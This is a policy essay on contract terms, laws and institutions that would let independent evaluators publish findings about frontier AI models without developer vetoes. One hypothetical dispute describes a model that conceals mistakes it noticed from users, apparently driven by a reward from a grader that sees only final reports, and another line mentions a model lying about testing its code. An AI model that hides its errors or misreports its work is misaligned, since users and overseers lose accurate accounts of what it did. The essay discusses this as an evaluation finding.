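In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for regular independent audits of the leading AI developers. They propose that disputes about redactions be settled by arbitration, or by a standards body once one exists. A company could correct facts and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, but it couldn't sway the conclusions. The audit record would include the company's objections where appropriate, so that readers could see how the auditor had dealt with them.

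The referee has to see the draft with and without the disputed words, because nobody can judge a redaction without knowing what it removes. A reluctant developer might propose a friendly referee, take months to agree on one, or claim that the secret is too valuable to show anyone. The two sides should therefore choose the referee and settle the confidentiality terms before testing begins. They should also set aside money for the referee then, because a developer can afford many more disputes than a nonprofit can.

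If the referee is late, the evaluator should publish without the disputed words. This favours the developer, but the evaluator can add a sentence later. The rule would be dangerous if the developer could dispute the evaluator's conclusions, which is another reason to protect those from the start.

### What readers should be able to find out

A redaction statement stops a developer from removing evidence without readers knowing. METR has published several. A good statement gives the number of passages removed, the reason for each removal, and whether the removals matter to the conclusions. ISED's advice to evaluators suggests a test for whether they matter. Readers need to know what the evaluator measured, how, and how far the result applies to other uses of the model, so a redaction matters if it hides any of these.

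The developer can make the statement useless by treating the existence of a redaction as confidential, as apparently happened in the review of OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator who wants the developer to hire her again may also write "no material effect" when she has doubts. Having the referee countersign the statement would make it harder to publish a misleading one.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary of an audit, with the auditor confirming that it is fair. This protects secrets, but it lets the company choose what to emphasise. The auditor can only sign or refuse, and few would refuse because a summary was slightly flattering. SecureBio prefers to publish its own report or statement beside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

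Readers also need to know what the developer was allowed to block. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published list the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an evaluator bound by the agreement could not have revealed them without permission. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They list limits on publication among the matters AEF-1 covers.

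Publishing terms also helps the next researcher. O'Hara notes that a person who can show a previous agreement when asking for data is in a strong position, though in some places getting a copy may take a freedom of information request. But a company could publish a generous contract and give its real instructions by telephone, so the contract should say that the published terms are the only ones.

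A standard clause in O'Hara's sample text forbids each side to use the other's name without written consent, presumably to prevent false endorsements. Read literally, it would let the ministry stop the economist from saying whose retraining scheme had failed. A short exception for truthfully identifying the source of the data would fix this.

A public register keeps studies from being dropped unnoticed. If the evaluator and the developer register a study before it starts, readers can ask what happened to it. A developer could get round this by asking for an informal "pilot" and registering the study only if the pilot goes well, so both sides have to register the study before the evaluator gets any access. They also have to record how it ended.

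The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, describes a more demanding form of registration, in which evaluators settle their approach and objectives, and even draft the report of results, before they start work on the model. The developer could then review a draft with blanks for the numbers and raise most of its objections before it knows whether the results are good or bad. It would still need to see the final text, because an evaluator may discover something nobody planned for.

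### Protection after publication

O'Hara's sample text lets either party end the agreement for any reason after a notice period. The ministry could not veto the economist's paper, but it could give notice on the day it read the draft, and she might lose the data before she finished revising. The text protects only publications that are already out. The agreement should let a researcher finish and publish work based on data she has already analysed, and should forbid the data holder from withdrawing access because of a finding.

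This term is the hardest of the nine to enforce, because a data holder can decline to renew the contract, or take six weeks to answer each question, and rarely has to say why. Brundage and colleagues accept that keeping payment independent of results isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on them. They want urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the company for money.

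A longer commitment would help in the meantime. Under a contract for one model, a developer can punish an evaluator for her report by choosing someone else for the next model. If it has publicly promised her access to its next three models, it would have to break that promise to drop her after her report on the first.

The last term lets the evaluator warn a regulator about a serious danger, whatever the developer has removed from the public report. One of the excerpts from OpenAI allows disclosures required by law or court order, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets the company take part in the proceedings. That doesn't cover a warning she thinks is necessary but isn't legally required to give. A developer could agree to such warnings but require 30 days' notice, or define "serious danger" so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. The contract should let her report in confidence,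 without notifying the developer, anything she reasonably believes could cause serious harm, though it can't make the regulator act.

### Where developers and auditors disagree

The proposals come from people with different problems, and none of them covers everything:

| | O’Hara's sample text | Brundage and colleagues | SecureBio's practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder's role in the draft | Comments and proposes changes | Corrects facts, adds evidence, responds | Points out confidential business information |
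| Who settles disputes | Senior officials on each side | An arbitrator or a standards body | Nobody named |
| What readers learn about removals | No term | Auditor confirms that a company's summary is fair | Whether removals affect the conclusions |
| Protection from reprisals | None, since either side may end the agreement for any reason | Payment that doesn't depend on results, and research into less dependent ways of paying | Funding never depends on results |

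The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member AI developers use outside assessors. Like advocates of auditing, it favours independent judgement and clear methods, but it would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want deep access in proportion to the audit, which could include training processes, decision records and staff interviews. Both sides would say that assessors should see what they need, but they differ over who decides what that is. In the forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they expect to be most informative. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected.

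The Frontier Model Forum also doesn't say who may publish, who decides on redactions or who settles disputes. It says protocols for sharing findings still need to be developed. The omission doesn't prove that its members oppose such terms, because the report describes existing practice and expressly leaves out broader auditing. Both sides have an interest in these terms, since the forum's members would have to submit to the audits, and staff of METR and Apollo Research, which might carry them out, helped write the auditing paper.

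Governments haven't settled the question either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its guidance covers how to run automated tests properly, but not how to interpret the results. UK AISI wrote in its account of the network's discussions that what evaluators should share "remains an open question".

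### A model clause

A contract could combine the nine terms like this:

> The evaluator will send the developer her draft 14 days before publication. The developer may comment on anything, and she will decide what to change. The developer may require her to remove only a secret on the attached list, information about an identifiable person, or details that would help somebody cause serious harm. Her scores and conclusions will stay in, worded so that they reveal none of these. By day 7, the developer must quote the words it wants removed, name the ground, explain the harm and suggest a replacement. She may publish everything else. If they disagree, the referee they chose before testing began will read both versions and decide by day 12. She will leave out the disputed words until the referee decides. She may say how much she removed, on what grounds, and whether it affects her conclusions.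 Before testing begins, both sides will publish this agreement, without the list of secrets, and enter the study in a public register. They will later record how the study ended. The developer will not end or reduce her access because of her findings. If the agreement ends for any reason, she may still publish under these terms. She may report a serious danger to a regulator at any time, in confidence and without telling the developer.

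### The clause in a dispute

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks in which its reasoning shows that it noticed its own mistake. In 46 of them (23%), the model leaves the mistake out of its report to the user. The evaluator offers an explanation in two sentences of her draft. In the first, she writes that the developer rewards the model in training whenever a second model, which reads only the final report, judges the task a success. In the second, she writes that an earlier version, trained before the developer introduced this reward, left out its mistakes in only 8 of 200 such tasks (4%).

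She sends the draft on day 0. On day 2, the developer's engineers tell her that in six of the 46 tasks the model had disclosed the mistake in a separate log that the user also received. She checks and finds that they are right about four. Correcting these lowers the figure to 42 out of 200, or 21%, and makes her report more accurate.

On day 5, the communications team asks her to replace "hides errors" with "does not always surface errors". She may ignore this, and does.

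The developer objects to both sentences on day 7. It quotes them and cites the third item on its list of secrets, its method for calculating rewards. It says a rival could read the first sentence and copy the method within weeks. It also wants the second sentence removed because the comparison draws attention to the change.

On day 8, she offers to write only that the developer "changed how it rewards the model during training", and to say in the second sentence that the earlier version came before "this change". The developer accepts the first substitution but still wants the comparison removed. They send both versions to the referee the next day.

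The referee rules on day 11 that the original first sentence revealed a listed secret, so the substitute replaces it. The second sentence stays, because a rival who learns that concealment rose from 4% to 21% still doesn't know what the developer did. The developer would clearly prefer that nobody saw the comparison, but that isn't one of the grounds for removing it.

On day 14, she publishes. In her redaction statement, she explains that she replaced one sentence because it described a training method on the agreed list. She adds that the change doesn't affect her measurements but does prevent readers from fully assessing her explanation for the increase. The developer posts a reply the same afternoon.

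Three months later, it gives another evaluator early access to its next model, saying it wants a fresh perspective. This may be true. She can't prove otherwise, and her contract covered only one model.

### Would developers still grant access?

A developer that dislikes these terms can refuse access to everyone. No study seems to compare how many data holders grant access under strict and loose terms, so the evidence is indirect.

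O'Hara reports that negotiations over data sometimes collapse after months or years. She says that decision-makers may fear what a study will show, or that researchers will find problems in the data. This supports the developers' side, since a veto would ease these fears. But she also describes refusals due to legal barriers, a lack of staff, worries about breaches, or the fact that nobody has shared the data before, and a veto would not address most of these.

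Some data holders have given way, including the New Zealand Police and Kypri's funder. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI admitted METR and Apollo without a general veto. But these data holders were under public pressure or dealing with someone who could do without the agreement. Anthropic still required newcomers to get its approval, so if strict terms do reduce access, new evaluators will probably lose the most.

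Suppose ten developers would admit evaluators who accept a veto over publication, but only six would admit them without one, and three of the ten have a model with a serious fault. If those three use their vetoes, the public reads seven clean reports and learns of no faults. Without vetoes, the public learns of 1.8 faults on average (30% of six) if developers with faulty models are as likely to refuse as the others. If all three developers with faulty models refuse, the public learns of no faults, but it can still find out which four developers refused if the evaluators say whom they asked. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

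Strict terms have a drawback in this example, because under a veto three developers would have learned privately about serious faults and might have repaired them. That benefit is worth keeping, but it doesn't require a veto over independent evaluations. A developer can still hire the same experts for private advice, as long as neither side presents the advice as independent.

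## What protection can come from outside the contract?

Constitutional free speech rights offer limited help to an evaluator who lacks the bargaining power to get good contract terms, because they mainly restrain governments. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops a federal agency from censoring her, but not a private company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. She also signed the contract, so a company that sues her can argue that it is only holding her to a promise.

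Free speech can still matter if a company asks a court to stop a researcher from publishing, as it did when NXP tried this in the Mifare case. But a signed promise would weaken the researcher's position in court, and a company that failed to get an order could still sue for damages or end the researcher's access to its data.

The researcher would have more protection if the data holder were a public body, but two American cases with opposite results show that this protection also has limits.

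### Stanford and the artificial heart

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, offered two academic institutions about $1.5 million each for a five-year study of an artificial heart. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. A contracting officer, who didn't have to be a scientist, could object. If the researchers disputed the objection, the same officer had another 60 days to rule, and after that the researchers could only sue.

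Stanford rejected this clause. The agency withdrew its offer on 31 August 1990 and gave the contract to St. Louis University six days later, according to Stanford University News Service's *U.S. District Court Rules Against Censorship of Research Data*. Stanford sued, and Judge Harold Greene ruled in its favour in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991).

Greene treated the clause as a prior restraint, a power to suppress speech before anyone hears it. American courts allow such restraints only in exceptional cases. This one was temporary, but that made no difference. The government conceded that it couldn't impose such a rule on scientists it didn't pay, so the case depended on whether paying them allowed it to.

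Earlier that year, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had let the government forbid staff at publicly funded family planning clinics to discuss abortion with patients. Greene found two important differences. Clinic staff could speak freely outside the funded programme, while Stanford's researchers couldn't discuss the project's results even in their own time. The Supreme Court had also said that conditions attached to university funding must not be vague or too broad.

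The heart contract failed that test because it let the officer block findings that "could create erroneous conclusions" or might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked whether this included damage to the agency's reputation, and who would decide that a conclusion was wrong. Since researchers couldn't know, careful ones would publish only what the officer had cleared. Greene ordered the agency to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

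Stanford had not objected to the part of the clause that protected personal and proprietary information. The ruling therefore left the check for confidential information in place and removed the agency's power over conclusions.

Greene was a trial judge, so his ruling doesn't bind other courts. An economist in the same position in the United States could still cite it in a dispute with a federal agency, but she would have to persuade the judge that the rules for conditions on funding should also apply to conditions on access to data.

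### Snepp and the CIA

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without showing it the manuscript, and had received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held him to his promise and awarded the government his profits from the book.

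The majority reasoned that Snepp had signed voluntarily, that he had held a position of great trust, and that the law required the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The majority thought he had broken his promise anyway, because a former agent may not realise that a harmless-looking detail exposes a source, while the agency might. The director had testified that some sources stopped working with the CIA after Snepp's book and others like it.

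Three justices dissented. They argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets, and Snepp had not revealed any.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The CIA claimed only a right to check for secrets, and the government accepted that Snepp could publish unclassified material. If he had submitted the book and disagreed with the agency about a passage, the agency would have had to ask a court to stop him. In the Stanford case, the officer could block a finding because of its conclusion, and the researchers would have had to go to court to challenge that decision.

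The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States* describes the ruling as one about government employment agreements. An AI developer has no statutory duty like the CIA's, so it couldn't rely on the whole argument, but it doesn't need to, because ordinary contract law already lets it enforce a promise. Snepp lost his earnings because he skipped the review, so an evaluator who has promised to show a developer her draft should do so, even if she is sure it contains no secrets.

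### European law

Newer laws deal directly with AI developers and technology companies. Suppose an evaluator working at a developer's office discovers that the developer released a model without running a biological weapons test promised in its safety policy. Her contract lets the developer refuse to allow publication, and it does. Would any of these laws let her publish anyway?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would greatly help the researcher if she were studying a social media platform. It lets researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. A national regulator decides who qualifies. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. The researcher must commit to publishing her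 results free of charge. The detailed rules have applied since October 2025.

A platform would find it hard to suppress a finding under this system, because publication is a condition of access. But Article 40 doesn't cover an AI developer's safety tests, so it wouldn't help the evaluator.

The EU's AI Act covers the relevant companies and lets the European Commission evaluate their general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and appoint independent experts to help. On 12 March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for using this power. Uuk (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He explains that the draft would give the Commission access to model weights, the systems that run them and everything the developers' own employees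 can see. The Commission could also make developers switch off any logging that would let them follow the tests.

This is better access than most evaluators get, and the developer couldn't stop an appointed expert from telling the Commission about the skipped test. But the draft has no rules on publishing the results, so the public might never hear about it. Uuk wants the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed.

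The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to protecting publication. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would make a serious risk worse or there is another exceptional reason.

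Thirty business days is six weeks, almost as long as a leading model usually stays ahead of its rivals, but it is at least a limit. An evaluator who tested the released model and found that it would help make a weapon could rely on this promise. The evaluator in the example has a harder case, because she learned about the skipped test from the company's internal records. The code also has a rule about including outside evaluators' reports in what companies send to the EU's AI Office, but it applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so her contract would still apply. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

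### State laws on audits and whistleblowers

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its passage as part of the background to the federal proposals that followed in June. An annual audit makes it more likely that somebody will notice a skipped test, but requiring an audit doesn't give the auditor a right to publish. If the developer owns the report or controls the public version, the auditor needs a separate right to correct or supplement it.

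Two Californian bills were meant to make auditing more reliable. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would then have a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, so that the public could report misconduct. These proposals might have produced better auditors, but an approved or enrolled auditor can still sign a contract that lets the client block her report.

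California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

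Suppose a member of the developer's biosecurity team told the evaluator about the skipped test. SB 53 would protect the employee if she reported it to the attorney general and reasonably believed that it posed such a danger, but it wouldn't give her the same protection if she told a newspaper. This part of the law doesn't protect the evaluator, because she doesn't work for the developer. That gap is strange now that METR's staff work inside Anthropic.

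A report to an authority such as the attorney general can be valuable, since an official may be able to act before a public argument begins. But it is a poor substitute for publication, because other researchers can't check the report and customers can't use it to decide whether to trust the model.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine outside audits, publication and reports to the government. Six members from both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said the act could form part of a larger bill ready for a vote in December.

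The bill provides for three kinds of outside report. Its financial thresholds cover a developer and its affiliates over three years:

| | Annual audit | Regular assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Same as for regular assessments |
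| Timing | Every year | At least every six months | Within seven days of finding that an earlier assessment no longer holds |
| Who sees it first | The developer | The developer and the government together | The developer and the government together |
| Who publishes it | The developer, within 30 days | The developer, within 30 days | The bill requires nobody to publish it |
| Who can challenge a redaction | The bill gives no procedure | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general | Not applicable |

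Under this bill, the skipped test would probably become public. Each year, an auditor would have to describe any important departure from the developer's safety policy, and the developer would have to publish the report. The developer could redact trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity and "risk-prevention mechanisms", and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but it couldn't redact something just because it was embarrassing. It would also have to describe what kind of material it had removed and why.

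"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a worryingly broad term. A developer might argue that naming the test it skipped would reveal how it looks for dangerous abilities. In the regular assessments, the developer could redact only as much as was reasonably necessary. An official who thought it had redacted too much could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, to review the redaction within 30 days. The Under Secretary could read the full report in private. Neither the assessor who wrote the report nor a journalist could ask for this review.

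The bill doesn't give auditors a right to publish their own account either, and developers could impose confidentiality requirements on them. For the regular assessments, these requirements would have to be narrow and protect trade secrets or confidential business information, so an assessor might still be free to say that she disagreed with the public version. The rule for annual audits doesn't limit confidentiality requirements in this way.

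The bill doesn't require supplemental reports to be published. This may be an oversight, but it affects the most urgent findings. If an assessor decided in March that her reassuring report from January was wrong, the government would know within a week, but the public might have to rely on the January report until the next regular assessment in July. Nobody could get the newer report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts these documents.

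The bill also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It might therefore not protect an evaluator who found that a model lied about testing its code.

In return, developers would no longer have to comply with some state laws. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) describes the aim as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace.

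The same commentary points out that the bill would still block state laws if the federal duties didn't survive. If a court struck down the duty to publish, states couldn't bring back their own laws. A court could do so under the First Amendment, because a developer might argue that the government can't force it to speak. Free speech law might then help developers keep findings secret while doing little for evaluators who want to publish them.

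The bill has no protection for whistleblowers, although the June draft it came from, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a subtitle that included it. An assessor could refer violations to the authorities, and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Members of the public could report serious incidents in confidence, but an employee who did so would have no new protection against losing their job.

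An employee might not be able to rely on SB 53. The U.S. House bill would block state rules on what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and how they report incidents. A ban on punishing employees doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, but the sponsors' summary apparently lists SB 53 among the blocked laws without an exception. Restoring the June draft's protection and extending it to outside evaluators would remove the doubt.

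### Journals and universities

Professional rules can cover some contracts that these laws don't. The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to disclose whether another party had the right to review a paper before it circulated. The economist would have to disclose the ministry's right to comment even if the ministry had never used it. The disclosure helps readers judge published papers, but they never see it if the ministry blocks the paper.

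The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements with sponsors that interfere with their access to the data, or with their freedom to analyse and publish it independently. Editors may ask to see the agreement. They can reject a paper written under such an agreement, but they can't make a sponsor release a paper it is withholding. They also can't always rely on authors to disclose the terms, since most of the drug trial articles that Kasenda and colleagues checked didn't mention the company's control over publication.

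Evaluators rarely need an editor's approval because they can publish reports on their own websites. They avoid the delays of journals but also lose this source of pressure. A funder or conference could easily adopt the economists' rule for AI evaluations, since the evaluator would only have to add a sentence about the developer's powers.

Universities can act earlier than editors because they help to negotiate the contracts. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Academic and Research Institutions* quotes two examples. In 1971 the University of Minnesota barred research contracts that limited full and prompt publication, except for reasons judged compelling in its own review process. The University of Pennsylvania's 1981 policy required unrestricted publication of all findings except where someone's privacy was at stake. Both policies gave the decision to the university instead of the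 sponsor. Like Oregon's policy, they may not cover a body that supplies only data.

A university that refuses bad terms may lose the work. St. Louis University apparently didn't object to the clause that Stanford rejected, and Stanford had to go to court to get its contract back. An AI developer can likewise turn to an evaluator that will accept its terms. In *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication*, Roth quotes Michelle Mello and colleagues, who suggest that universities make their shared position clearer and say that a standard agreement for all of them would help even more. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard could do the same for evaluators, but only if enough of them refused work that didn't meet it.

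### An independent body for clearing outputs

These rules mostly leave the developer in control of what is released. But in a statistical agency's enclave, agency staff, rather than the ministry, would check the economist's tables.

A similar body for AI would arrange access to models from several developers, admit qualified evaluators and clear their outputs itself. Each developer would give the body a list of secrets in advance and could comment on drafts, but couldn't block publication on its own. If a developer objected to a passage that the body had cleared, it would have to ask a court to stop publication, as the CIA would have had to do if Snepp had submitted his book.

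Such a body would need a legal right of access. If participation were voluntary, a developer could leave after a bad report. The Commission's draft rules show what this right might cover, including the weights, the systems that run them and the access that employees have. The body would also need internal records and interviews, because nobody can discover a skipped test by inspecting a model's weights.

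An outside body could check evaluators' files without holding its own copy of the model's weights, which would be another target for thieves and would need a lot of expensive hardware to run. Evaluators could work on the developer's servers and send their files to the body's checkers. Because the developer would still run the machines, the body would have to confirm that the model being tested was the one the developer used or sold. It would need technical staff to do this, and it would have to clear files within days. A new agreement for each model would take too long.

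The body's independence would be harder to secure. Developers shouldn't be able to choose its staff or cut its budget. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to pay for a federal register, and a similar fee could fund the work of clearing outputs. The body's checkers also shouldn't be hoping for jobs at the companies they check. Uuk recommends that the Commission's experts wait 12 months before joining a developer. He would also count research funding and free computing access, which the draft overlooks, as ties to the industry. A strict version of that rule could exclude METR. Because qualified people are scarce, he would not let past ties disqualify anyone until August 2028.

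A government body would bring a different danger. Officials may want their country's AI companies to succeed, or may want to keep a model's abilities secret for military reasons. The body could also bind its staff with agreements like Snepp's. Evaluators should therefore not be its employees, and it should control what they publish only on the listed grounds. In the United States, moving the decision from a company to a public agency would at least make it subject to the First Amendment. If the agency blocked an evaluator's conclusions on vague grounds, she could use Greene's reasoning against it, which she can't do against a developer.

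The FRONTIER Act would give a small part of this role to an Under Secretary, who would read full reports and could rule on redactions. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the work. Even so, Congress could make the arrangement much more useful by letting assessors request a review and requiring the developer to restore the disputed words if it loses.
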